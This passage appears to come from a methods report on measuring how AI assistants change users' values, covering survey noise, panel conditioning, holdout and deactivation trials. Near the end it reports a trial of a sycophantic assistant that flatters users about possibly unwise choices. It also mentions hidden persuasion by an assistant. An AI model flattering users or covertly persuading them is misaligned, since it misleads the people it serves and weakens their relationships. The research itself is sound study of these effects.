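The last column is calculated from the reliability, as for Ruth's scale. Reliability varies widely among values, with a median of 0.84 for items on sex and sexuality, including abortion, and 0.49 for items on race. One of the items closest to Schwartz's values, on whether it matters more for children to obey or to think for themselves, had a reliability of 0.82. Kiley and Vaisey found some updating on that question and suggest that having children may change people's views on it. They also found that combining several related questions into a scale made answers more consistent without changing the estimate of updating, so auditors can reduce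 noise this way without hiding drift.

Longer panels show more change. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, analysed 609 items from seven panels, some lasting decades, in five countries. They fitted a straight line to each person's answers over time. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55 to 70% of the variation, lasting change within people for 3 to 8%, and noise or passing fluctuation for 22 to 37%. Views on gender roles and civil liberties changed very little, while life satisfaction and judgments of one's finances changed more.

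Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, disputes the idea that lasting change is rare in adulthood. According to Edelmann and colleagues, 297 of the 428 questions Lersch analysed best fitted a model of gradual personal change, and 112 best fitted a model of settled positions. But the average change was only about 0.07 SD over ten years. The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because most people may change a little on most things over a decade while very few change detectably in two years.

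### Life events that raise use and change values

Lersch argues that adults change, partly on evidence that people's attitudes and values shift after major life transitions. These shifts can be small. In one study cited by Edelmann and colleagues, the largest effect was that people who completed graduate degrees in the humanities, arts or social sciences became about 0.2 SD more relativist about morality than people without a college degree. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, cite a finding that half of the GSS respondents who lost their jobs between 2006 and 2008 changed their views on redistribution. They question whether anyone could be sure these changes were real, since unreliable answers would produce many differences anyway.

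Like the break-ups imagined for the 28-day trial, such events can also make people use an assistant more, so that it appears responsible for the change. Someone who loses her job, for example, may ask an assistant to rewrite her CV and explain her benefits.

Suppose 1,000 people have the same age, temperament and values in January. In March, 100 of them lose their jobs and come to value security 10 points more. The assistant has no effect on anyone's values, but 60% of those who lost their jobs become heavy users, compared with 10% of the others.

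| | Heavy users | Light users | Change in value placed on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost job | 60 | 40 | +10 |
| Kept job | 90 | 810 | 0 |
| Average change | +4.0 | +0.5 | |

Heavy users end up 3.5 points further toward security. Adjusting for January traits cannot remove any of this difference, because everyone was identical in January. In a real sample, adjusting for traits that predict job loss would help a little, but it would not account for who actually lost a job in March.

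Asking about job loss at each wave would solve the problem in this example. Among people who lost their jobs, heavy and light users both moved 10 points, and among the others neither group moved. The month of the event also matters, because if Ruth's use doubled in February and she was dismissed without warning in March, the dismissal did not cause the increase.

Auditors also need dates because the assistant may have caused the event. If it persuaded Ruth to leave her husband and the separation then changed her values, the separation is part of how the assistant affected her. Adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the auditors want to measure. Even if the conversations clearly came first, they may not have caused the separation, since an unhappy marriage could have led to both.

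Event questions also measure severity poorly. Suppose the 60 heavy users who lost their jobs had fewer savings and moved 12 points, while the 40 light users who lost theirs moved 7. The average is still 10, but comparing heavy and light users who lost their jobs now shows a 5-point difference that the assistant didn't cause. Some causes have no clear date, such as a slowly worsening illness or months of rumours about redundancies, and others will be missing from any list the auditors write.

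### What to expect over a month, six months and a year

The GSS intervals are too long to show directly how much people change within a year. *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture* (Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues, 2021) studied the same question with waves three months apart, but listed the short interval as a limitation because it made change less likely. The figures for lasting change below are therefore extrapolations, which assume that the change of 0.07 SD over ten years and the 1.6% who changed their answer on abortion over two years accumulated at a steady rate.

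| Interval | Average lasting shift | Lasting changes per 1,000 people, abortion item | SD of individual changes from noise, typical value item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.0006 SD | Fewer than 1 | About 0.8 SD |
| Six months | 0.0035 SD | 4 | About 0.8 SD |
| One year | 0.007 SD | 8 | About 0.8 SD |

So over a year, auditors should expect the average on a settled value to stay almost the same, while individuals appear to change a great deal. At this pace, the average would take about 14 years to shift by 0.1 SD.

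The noise figure is less certain for one month than for a year. Hout and Hastings estimated reliability from interviews two years apart, so the noise includes any mood or worry that passed in between. Over a month, the same worry might affect both answers, and individual scores would then vary less. But a worry that began between the waves could look like lasting drift until a later wave showed that it had passed.

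A flat average can also hide real change in both directions. Keskintürk and colleagues break an average shift into the share of people who changed, how far they moved, and the balance between the two directions. If 20% of a sample rose by 20 points and 10% fell by 20, the average would rise by only 2 points, although 30% of the sample had moved by 20 points.

Opinions on issues in the news can change much faster than settled values. Support for legalising marijuana rose from roughly 35% of US adults in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later, or more than 2.5 points a year, although some of that rise came from younger generations replacing older ones. Opinions about chatbots are probably even less settled. The shift of about 0.15 SD toward confiding in a chatbot during the 28-day trial is far larger than we would expect from GSS data for a settled attitude over a month, but the GSS has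 no comparable question about a technology that people were still getting to know. For such questions, auditors have to measure the baseline over the same weeks in people who don't use the assistant.

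## How being surveyed changes the answers

Auditors can measure that baseline only by questioning people, and being questioned can change people's answers, an effect called survey reactivity. When the effect builds up over repeated waves of a survey, researchers call it panel conditioning. The 2008 General Social Survey (GSS) offers a good test of it because it included both people who had already done the interview and people who had not.

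### Veterans and newcomers in one survey

Halpern-Manners (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, compared the 2008 answers of people who had joined the General Social Survey (GSS) in 2006 with those of people who joined in 2008. The 2006 group had already lost everyone who refused a second interview, so to make the comparison fair, he kept only the people in the 2008 group who gave a second interview in 2010. That left 1,536 people in the 2006 group and 1,581 in the 2008 group, who had lived through the same events and were about equally willing to return.

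Answers to 35 of 297 items (12%) differed between the groups at p < 0.05, when chance alone would produce about 15. Ten (3%) still differed after correction for the number of tests. As a check, the groups were also compared on 19 questions that were new to everyone in 2008, and none differed after correction. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche later published the analysis as *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (2017) and called the evidence convincing for at least some items.

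| Answer in 2008 | Veterans | Newcomers | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 1.2% | 7.9% | < 0.01 |
| Thought public assistance for Black Americans was about right | 53.5% | 43.6% | 0.02 |
| Supported a right to make hateful speeches in public | 67.1% | 60.8% | 0.06 |
| Refused to report their income | 4.3% | 6.1% | 0.08 |
| Thought sex before marriage always or almost always wrong | 34.9% | 30.8% | 0.10 |
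| Answered a question about antibiotics and viruses correctly | 65.6% | 59.4% | 0.25 |

The differences were concentrated in questions about private facts, household composition, contested political and moral issues, and knowledge of science, though the science differences were not significant after correction. Many other questions on equally contested issues showed no difference, so auditors can't predict from the topic alone which answers will be affected. The value questions mentioned earlier, on children obeying and thinking for themselves, showed no clear difference. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* also reports little evidence of panel conditioning in Pew's national panel.

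### Why a question can change the next answer

A question can start a train of thought that continues after the survey. Halpern-Manners asked 7,654 members of a US online panel two of four questions, chosen at random, about arrest, marijuana, petty theft and drunk driving. Some returned after a month and others after a year, and everyone who returned answered all four. After a month, people who had already seen the drunk-driving question were 5.6 percentage points more likely to say they had driven drunk. For petty theft the difference was 4.5 points, although the evidence was weaker (p < 0.10). There was no clear difference for arrests or marijuana, which people rarely forget. Halpern-Manners suspects that the first survey prompted people to search their memories, and that minor offences came back to them later. After a year, there was no difference on any of the four questions.

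The two gaps were larger among people who had belonged to the online panel for six months or less, at 17.5 and 11 points. Auditors who recruit from such panels may therefore see less reactivity than they would in people who seldom answer surveys.

People may also change their answers, or their behaviour, because they want to be consistent. A question about exercise can remind someone that she exercises less than she thinks she should, and she can ease her discomfort at this by exercising more or by saying that she does. But if Ruth's view of her career has changed since she rated it at 50 in January, and she remembers that rating, she may say 50 again in July to avoid seeming fickle, and the auditors would miss the change.

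NORC, the research organisation that runs the GSS, warns that some panel members learn to shorten the interview by answering "no" to questions that lead to further questions. Halpern-Manners found little sign of this in the GSS, where interviews averaged 110 minutes for returning respondents and 115 for new ones. An audit could still encourage this by asking people each month whether they had discussed a personal matter with the assistant, then asking ten more questions of those who said yes. Fewer people would report such discussions as they learned the pattern. Asking everyone the same number of follow-up questions removes the incentive to say no.

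Participants may also guess what the study is for and answer accordingly, which researchers call a demand effect. French, Miles and colleagues point out in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (2021) that people who know which treatment they received may exaggerate its benefits if they want it to become more widely available. Assistant users who fear new restrictions could play down their dependence, and people who dislike AI could exaggerate it. Auditors can make the purpose harder to guess by mixing the important items with questions about sleep, work and friends. They can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about.

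### The size of the effect on behaviour

*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 trials with more than 104,000 participants. Each trial randomly assigned some people to answer questions and others to answer none, fewer, or unrelated ones, then compared the groups' health behaviour. The questions shifted behaviour by an average of 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). The estimate was the same for objective records as for self-reports, which suggests that the questions changed behaviour itself and not just how people reported it.

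Even this small figure may be too high. In the six preregistered trials, the estimate was −0.02 SD (−0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 in the other 37. The review also found signs that trials with positive results were more likely to be published. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015), an earlier review, estimated an effect of 0.24 from 116 published tests that included consumer and charitable behaviour. It found little support for the main psychological explanations, including discomfort at inconsistency. In a commentary on that review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) saw only a limited case for using questions to improve public health.

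None of these figures measures a change in values. But if a questionnaire shifted the average value by 0.06 SD, or 1.2 points on Ruth's scale, the shift would be about 17 times the 0.0035 SD extrapolated earlier for ordinary change over six months. Auditors without a comparison group could easily mistake it for drift.

### The Solomon four-group design

Auditors can measure reactivity with a Solomon four-group design. They randomly assign people to have the assistant or go without it, and separately to answer the January questionnaire or skip it. Everyone answers in July. In the invented results below, people who answered in January averaged 50 on career importance. Because the assignment was random, those who skipped it would have averaged about 50 too.

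| Group | July average if everyone reacts equally | July average if only users react further |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and January questionnaire | 56 | 56 |
| January questionnaire only | 54 | 54 |
| Assistant only | 55 | 53 |
| Neither | 53 | 53 |

Scores among people with neither the assistant nor the January questionnaire rose from about 50 to 53, so life and public events account for 3 points. Scores among people with only the questionnaire reached 54, so the questionnaire added 1 point.

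If everyone reacts equally, the assistant adds 2 points whether or not people answered in January:

56 − 54 = 2

55 − 53 = 2

The reactivity cancels, and an ordinary two-group trial would give the right answer. If only users react further, the assistant still appears to add 2 points among people who answered in January, but it adds nothing among the rest:

56 − 54 = 2

53 − 53 = 0

In that case, the assistant changed only people whom the questionnaire had already prompted to think about their careers. A trial that gave everyone the January questionnaire would show an effect of 2 points in both cases. Most people who use an assistant never fill in such a questionnaire, so that result could be entirely wrong for them.

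The drawback of this design is that it needs a large sample. The test for a combined effect subtracts one difference between groups from another, which doubles the standard error compared with a two-group trial of the same total size. With 3,200 people split evenly and a standard deviation of 20 in July, the 95% confidence interval around a combined effect of 2 points would run from about −0.8 to 4.8. Auditors would need four times as many people to match the precision of the two-group trial. French and colleagues recommend the design only when several features of a trial suggest that reactivity will seriously bias it.

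### When reactivity does not cancel

The same questionnaire can affect assistant users and a holdout group differently. Suppose auditors ask everyone each month how distressed they would be without an AI assistant. Some users may realise how much they rely on theirs and cut their use from 30 minutes a day to 20, while the holdout group has no assistant use to cut. If the assistant's effect on users' values is proportional to use, a 3-point effect shrinks to 2 for them, and the auditors will underestimate its effect on people who aren't surveyed.

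The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because users who have just thought about their reliance on the assistant may take its advice more seriously. The auditors could avoid both problems by asking about dependence only in the final wave, after the questions on values, or by asking only a random subset of users throughout. They would lose the monthly record of dependence with the first option and have fewer people in it with the second.

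A questionnaire can also give the comparison group part of the treatment. If an assistant changes career goals mainly by encouraging people to think about them, a long questionnaire about career goals will prompt some of the same thinking in both groups, and the difference between the groups will shrink. A trial in which every arm changes, such as the five-day trial described later, is therefore hard to interpret without a group that skipped the early questions. French and colleagues add that questioning one group more heavily can make more of its members drop out.

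### Fresh samples, rotating items and fewer waves

A fresh sample is a new group that answers for the first time when the panel answers again. If the panel averages 54 in July and the fresh sample averages 52, the earlier questionnaire may have added 2 points, or less ambitious people may have left the panel. To rule out dropout as the cause, Halpern-Manners kept only newcomers who later returned. This method requires recruiting more people and waiting another wave, and it assumes that similar people drop out of each group. He tested that assumption on traits such as age, race and party affiliation and found no clear difference.

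Researchers who can't afford fresh samples sometimes compare people who have completed many waves with people who have completed few. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* does this with Austrian voters. This comparison is weaker than one with a fresh sample, because someone who stays for 23 waves probably differs from someone who has just joined. For auditors of an assistant, fresh samples have a problem too, because nobody randomly assigned the July recruits to use or avoid the assistant. Auditors would do better to assign everyone in January and wait until July to survey part of each arm, as in the Solomon design.

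Auditors can also rotate the items, so that each person answers only some of them in each wave. If each item goes to a new random half of the sample every time, about a quarter of the sample will answer it in two consecutive waves, and about an eighth in three. The auditors can still compare group averages, but they can follow individual changes in far fewer people.

Fewer waves give people less practice and more time to forget. Halpern-Manners concluded from earlier studies that reactivity usually appears when waves are a month or less apart, appears inconsistently at gaps of up to a year, and rarely appears beyond that. His own GSS results, however, came from a two-year gap. Monthly waves are therefore the riskiest, but auditors who drop them can't tell when a change happened, and with only two waves they can't separate noise from real change.

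They could also skip the January questionnaire and rely on random assignment to make the groups similar. If January and July answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the January answers removes about half of the variance in the July answers (0.7² = 0.49). A trial without the January answers therefore needs nearly twice as many people for the same precision.

### When the scale changes its meaning

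Both the assistant and the survey itself can change how a person uses a scale. According to studies that Halpern-Manners cites, first-time respondents in a long-running German panel were more likely than repeat respondents to choose one of the top three points for life satisfaction. The repeat respondents may have become less satisfied, more candid or more used to the scale, and the ratings alone can't show which.

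People's understanding of ordinary words can change too. In January, Ruth might take "someone you discuss important matters with" to mean a friend or relative. By July she might count the assistant, which would raise her social support score even though she doesn't see people any more often.

To detect such shifts, auditors can ask participants to rate a fixed description of another person. Suppose everyone reads about Anna, who works most weekends to win promotion. In July, the users and the holdout group both rate their own ambition at 54, but the users rate Anna's at 64 and the holdout group rates it at 70. The users therefore place themselves 10 points below Anna, compared with 16 for the holdout group, which suggests that the users have become more ambitious while using the scale more strictly. This method works only if people judge themselves and Anna by the same standard. The description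 also gives participants something else to think about, which could change their answers.

### Answers written with the assistant

Some people will use the assistant to write their survey answers. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied how such help affects political opinions. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from their rating, their reasons or their paragraph. Participants could edit the AI paragraphs until they reflected their opinion, but changed only 23% of them. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI version to their own.

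Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more alike. The least confident-sounding tenth gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained less than 3. The distortions were smaller but still present when the model only rewrote or improved the person's own paragraph.

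The same distortion could affect an audit that scores people's views from written responses, though Röttger and colleagues did not study survey answers. If Ruth writes her own answer in January and has the assistant write it in July, she may appear more certain even though her opinion hasn't changed. Comparing her with the holdout group won't remove the error, because people without the assistant have to write their own answers. A distortion of 4.5 points would be more than twice the 2-point effect in the invented trial.

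Warnings about the distortion did not make writers edit more or prefer the AI text less, so a reminder on the questionnaire may not be enough. Numerical ratings avoid the problem of wording if people choose the numbers themselves. Instead of collecting written answers, auditors could interview everyone by telephone, but this costs more and may make people less willing to admit that they confide in a machine.

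## Comparison groups kept off the assistant

To learn how people would have changed without the assistant, auditors need a holdout group. People in this group are randomly assigned to go without the assistant or one of its features, but they answer the same questions as everyone else. The 28-day ChatGPT trial had no such group. Other researchers have since kept people off a chatbot by giving them something else to do or by paying them to stop.

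### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) of Princeton University randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle on the New York Times website. Both groups had to spend at least ten minutes a day on their task for 21 days and upload time-stamped screenshots as proof. Participants did their task an average of 6.6 days a week, which adds up to at least 3.3 hours over the three weeks.

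Because the comparison group also had a task, both groups spent time typing at a screen and received the same reminders and surveys. If the comparison group had done nothing, any difference might have come from keeping a daily commitment to the study. But the games may have had their own effects. If people compared Wordle scores with friends and felt closer to them, an equal benefit from Replika would not have shown up as a difference between the groups.

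Participants completed a loneliness scale and a "social health" scale about friendships, relatives and sense of belonging. They also rated how much their daily task had helped or harmed their social lives. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The chatbot group did report a stronger desire for company on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), but not on day 21. The questions were about what people wanted "right now", so the difference looks more like a passing state than drift. Guingrich and Graziano describe it as a rise in the chatbot group, although a fall among the word-game players could also explain it.

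The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. With 78 people finishing in the chatbot group and 77 in the other, a comparison of final scores alone had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD, which would be 9 points on Ruth's career scale.

Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had continued playing, while 22% of the chatbot group had continued chatting. Replika was therefore less habit-forming than the games for people who had been told to use it. People who choose Replika may find it harder to stop using.

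### The claim about humanlike chatbots

Random assignment supports the comparisons between the two groups, but not the finding that Guingrich and Graziano emphasise most. They propose that people who want more company see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that this perception increases the conversations' effect on their social lives. This finding comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third.

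In the chatbot group, the first link had a coefficient of 0.54 and the second 0.30. Multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.33), a little over half of the total association between wanting company and reporting an impact. But the researchers did not assign anyone to want company or to see Replika as humanlike. Participants rated its humanlike qualities and its impact in the same surveys, so finding the conversations helpful may have led some of them to see Replika as more humanlike.

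The word-game group gives another reason for doubt. Players who attributed more humanlike qualities to the games also reported a larger impact on their social lives, with a coefficient of 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. It seems unlikely that word games affected players' social lives by seeming humanlike, so part of this association may reflect that some people give stronger answers to every question. The first link in the chain was close to zero among the word-game players, which is why Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the full chain is specific to the chatbot.

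This analysis also measures impact by the participants' own judgment of how the chatbot affected them. On the social health scale, which asked about their lives without mentioning the chatbot, people who saw Replika as more humanlike scored no differently from the rest. Researchers could test the proposed cause by randomly assigning people to more and less humanlike versions of one chatbot and recording how much time they spend with friends.

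### A comparison group that went on using AI

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks and asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day discussing personal and social matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi. The other 60 continued to use AI and the internet as usual, as a check on how the season or outside events might change people's answers.

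Attachment to AI rose by an average of 61% in the active group and 28% in the baseline group. The difference of 33 percentage points was significant, but its confidence interval was wide (2 to 64). Dependence on AI rose by about 9% in both groups.

The baseline group may have become more attached because its members were using AI too. When they were recruited, 38% used at least one of the four chatbots more than once a week. Averaging each person's percentage change may also have contributed. If one person moves from 1 to 2 on a 5-point scale and another from 2 to 1, their changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, even though the group's mean score hasn't changed. The two groups also answered different questions, since the active group rated its assigned chatbot and the baseline group rated AI in general.

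When a comparison group receives some of the treatment, researchers call it contamination. In the invented trial described earlier, assistant users rose from 50 to 56 on career importance, and people without the assistant rose to 54. If some people in the comparison group use the assistant as much as the users do, their average rises too and the estimated effect shrinks:

| Share of comparison group using the assistant | Comparison group in July | Estimated effect | People needed for the same chance of detecting it |
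|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 2 | 1× |
| 25% | 54.5 | 1.5 | 1.8× |
| 50% | 55 | 1 | 4× |
| 75% | 55.5 | 0.5 | 16× |

Some people in the assistant group may also ignore it, so the general formula uses both shares:

estimated effect = full effect × (share using it in the assistant group − share using it in the comparison group)

Auditors who know what share of each group used the assistant can recover the full effect. If everyone in the assistant group and half of the comparison group used it, they would divide the estimate of 1 by the difference between the shares, 0.5, to get the full effect of 2. They would also have to divide the confidence interval, so with 1,600 people in each group, an interval of about 0 to 2 would become about 0 to 4. The calculation assumes that group assignment affects people's answers only through their use of the assistant, and the result applies only to people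 whose use depended on the assignment.

Dropping everyone in the comparison group who used an assistant would undo the benefit of random assignment. Comparing people by minutes of use had the same effect in the 28-day trial.

Preventing contamination is easier in a laboratory. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) let its comparison group search with Google but blocked the main AI sites and turned off AI summaries in the search results. The paper acknowledges that students no longer normally search this way. Over six months, auditors would also have to deal with AI features in people's phones, email and office software.

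### Paying users to stop

Social media researchers have dealt with a similar problem, since most people who might use Facebook have already tried it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. These participants spent more time with family and friends, watched more television alone and reported greater well-being. They also became less politically polarised but knew less about the news, which an audit measuring only polarisation would have missed.

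After deactivation, people also used Facebook much less and placed a lower value on it. Allcott and colleagues concluded that standard measures may overstate how much users gain from Facebook. For a drift audit, the lower valuation is itself a change in preference. It also means the price a user demands for giving up an assistant may partly reflect the habit of using it.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to AI assistants. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users in the United States and ended up with 625 who had used it for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and would give up AI for $40 a week. More than four fifths used it mostly for productivity. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to stop for one day. The comparison group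 stopped for a day so that everyone would experience abstaining, which the researchers hoped would reduce dropout and make participants less likely to give the answers they thought were wanted.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new conversations, including any on a phone. Participants earned an $80 bonus for staying off these services for two weeks, or $5.71 for one day. Among participants who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully, according to the extension and their own reports.

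Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The two-week group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state, general well-being or time spent working. The gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, so a shorter trial would probably have found a smaller effect.

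In the Princeton trial, adding a chatbot did not significantly change loneliness. That seems to conflict with this result, but the trial could not reliably have detected an effect of 0.10 SD. It also gave people a companion app, while Zhao and colleagues took away a tool that most participants used for work and information. Some participants wrote that they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

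Dropout is the main weakness of the deactivation trial. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had left, compared with 14% of the two-week group, perhaps because the one-day group had so little money at stake. Including everyone would have reduced the 0.10 SD difference to zero if the people who left the one-day group had become about 0.4 SD less lonely relative to those who stayed, and the people who left the two-week group were typical of it. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout in two ways and got similar estimates, but such methods can account only for recorded differences.

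### Rival products and dependence at work

An AI assistant is easier to replace than Facebook. Someone who leaves Facebook loses access to friends who use only Facebook, but a person who can't open ChatGPT can ask Claude or Gemini the same question. Auditors who withhold only one product may therefore be comparing users of one assistant with users of another. Zhao and colleagues blocked rival assistants in the browser, but their automated check covered only ChatGPT accounts, so they would have had to rely on participants to report using Gemini on a phone.

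Self-reports of AI use are not very reliable. Two weeks after the deactivation trial ended, people in the two-week group reported using AI 0.43 SD less than the others did. But the ChatGPT records that about half of the original sample shared showed no significant difference between the groups in messages or time. The trial therefore doesn't clearly show a lasting fall in demand like the one Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook.

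Giving up the assistant can also disrupt a person's life in ways unrelated to drift. If Ruth uses an assistant to write her ward's rotas and loses it for two weeks, she may work late, see less of her friends and feel worse about her career. The auditors could mistake her frustration for a change in values. Measuring her again once she has found another way to do the rotas would help them tell the difference. The people who depend most on an assistant may also refuse to take part. The $40 limit in the deactivation trial excluded anyone who would have asked for more.

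In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), researchers instead asked 11 South Korean workers who depended on language models to go without them for four days. The participants kept a diary of each time they wanted to use one. Because the researchers expected going without to be stressful, they told participants they could leave at any time. A study this small, with no comparison group, can't measure an average effect, but it can help auditors learn which disruptions to ask about.

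### When stopping does not undo the change

A withdrawal trial compares people who stop using the assistant with people who continue. Both groups have already used it, so any change that remains after stopping is present in both.

Suppose an assistant raised its users' career ratings by 8 points over a year. In the next two months, people who continue using it rise by another point, and people who stop fall by 2. They are now 9 and 6 points above where they would have been without the assistant:

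9 − 6 = 3

The trial detects an effect of 3 points but not the 6 points that remain in both groups. If the original change were permanent and further use added nothing, the trial would detect no effect.

Some outcomes fade faster than others when people stop using a product. News knowledge needs constant updating, so it can fall within four weeks of leaving Facebook. A false belief picked up from an assistant last year may remain until something corrects it, and a person who moved to another city on the assistant's advice will still live there after deleting the app.

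Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the two-week group was still 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey, so dropout is an even bigger concern here than in the main result. Loneliness fell more during the trial among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among those who used it more each day. The effects of use might build up over years, but people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

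People who quit by choice do not make a good holdout group. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who responded again, 331 still used chatbots. The other 108 may have quit because they had made new friends, in which case the friendships could explain why they felt better. And because 63% of the original sample did not respond again, those who did may not be typical of either the people who kept using chatbots or the people who quit.

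### Newcomers, existing users and new features

Auditors can also withhold an assistant from people who have never used one, or delay a new feature for some existing users. The three designs measure different effects:

| Design | Who takes part | What the difference measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold from newcomers | People who don't yet use an assistant | The effect of starting | Such people are increasingly rare and may not be typical |
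| Withdraw from users | Users willing to stop | Change that fades after stopping, plus the effect of further use | Lasting changes cancel out |
| Delay a feature | Existing users of one assistant | The effect of adding the feature | It does not measure the effect of the whole assistant |

Withholding the assistant from some newcomers comes closest to the comparison that defines assistant-caused drift, because neither group has been affected by an assistant before. But Zhao and colleagues expect such trials to become harder as the number of non-users falls. Someone who still hasn't used AI by 2026 may distrust it, have little use for it or lack a good internet connection, and she may react to it differently from Ruth.

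Delaying a feature avoids many of the practical problems. For example, a company about to let its assistant remember past conversations could give this memory to a random half of its users in January and to the rest in July. Nobody would lose a tool they rely on, so the company would not have to pay people to stay away. The six-month comparison would include lasting changes as well as temporary ones. If the second half changed in the same way after July, the auditors could be more confident in the result. But they would need the company's cooperation, and some people in the delayed group might switch to a rival that already offers memory.

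*The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, a longer randomised trial at the Oxford Internet Institute, is testing how several months of using language models affect people's views of one another. It is due to run until December 2026. The researchers plan to compare different types of use and to test whether a model's apparent gender changes what people believe about men and women. The institute's project description includes no results and no mention of a group without AI. If every arm uses an assistant, the trial will have the same limitation as the 28-day one.

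## Trials that change one behaviour: sycophancy and personalisation

A single-feature comparison measures how one property of an assistant affects the people who use it. Researchers randomly assign people to versions of the assistant that differ in that property, such as how readily it agrees with them or whether it remembers earlier conversations. The property can also be a concealed aim, like the hidden persuasion in the eight-week trial that the next section covers. Because everyone in the trial uses an assistant, this design can't measure the effect of having one.

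Suppose users' ratings of career importance rise by 7 points with a version of the assistant that praises their plans, and by 5 points with a version that doesn't. The praise then added 2 points, but as in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, nobody can tell how much of the other 5 would have happened without any assistant.

This design is easier to run than one with a holdout group because nobody has to give up a tool they rely on. A company that finds a 2-point effect of praise also knows what to change. AI use outside the trial can still contaminate the comparison, for example if someone assigned to the plain version uses a flattering one at home.

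### Three weeks of advice from a sycophantic AI

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five preregistered studies of how it affects close relationships. For the longest, they recruited 1,400 US adults and randomly assigned them to four arms for three weeks:

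| Arm | What the AI did | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Agreed with the user's views and supported them | 12 conversations, with surveys throughout |
| Neutral | Offered several perspectives without taking a side | 12 conversations, with surveys throughout |
| Challenging | Questioned the user's views and argued against them | 12 conversations, with surveys throughout |
| No AI | Nothing | First and last surveys only |

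All three versions ran on the same GPT-4o model, with the same instructions on tone and format. Because language models tend to flatter unprompted, the researchers passed each neutral reply through a model a second time to remove validating language. The trial therefore compares replies with added flattery to replies with flattery removed, not to ordinary ChatGPT replies.

The final sample was 1,364 people. In each session, participants chose one of 16 prompts about something possibly unwise that they were considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote prompts about these situations because uncritical agreement could do real damage in them. Sycophancy would probably have a smaller effect over an ordinary month of use, which also includes tasks like finding recipes and working on spreadsheets.

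Compared with the neutral arm, the sycophantic arm showed two differences:

| Outcome | Sycophantic arm compared with neutral | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | −0.03 | 0.72 |
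| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | −0.08 | 0.30 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 | 0.86 |

The question about advisers named the participant's own chatbot, so the answers are partly a rating of that chatbot. Someone with a more agreeable chatbot will be more inclined to consult it, even if she thinks as highly of her friends as before. The satisfaction question is better evidence of a wider change because it is about life outside the conversations. But the researchers had registered it as an exploratory measure, and participants saw other people as often as before.

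Here d is the difference between arms in SD units. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate it in two ways. For outcomes measured repeatedly, they average each person's answers over the weeks and divide the difference between arms by the SD of those averages. For outcomes measured once at the end, they divide by the SD within the arms. Averaging reduces noise, which lowers the SD, so the first method gives slightly larger values. On Ruth's scale, with an SD of 20 and a reliability of 0.7, the average of three answers has an SD of about 18, so a 2-point effect gives a d of 0.11 instead of 0.10.

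### The course of the shift

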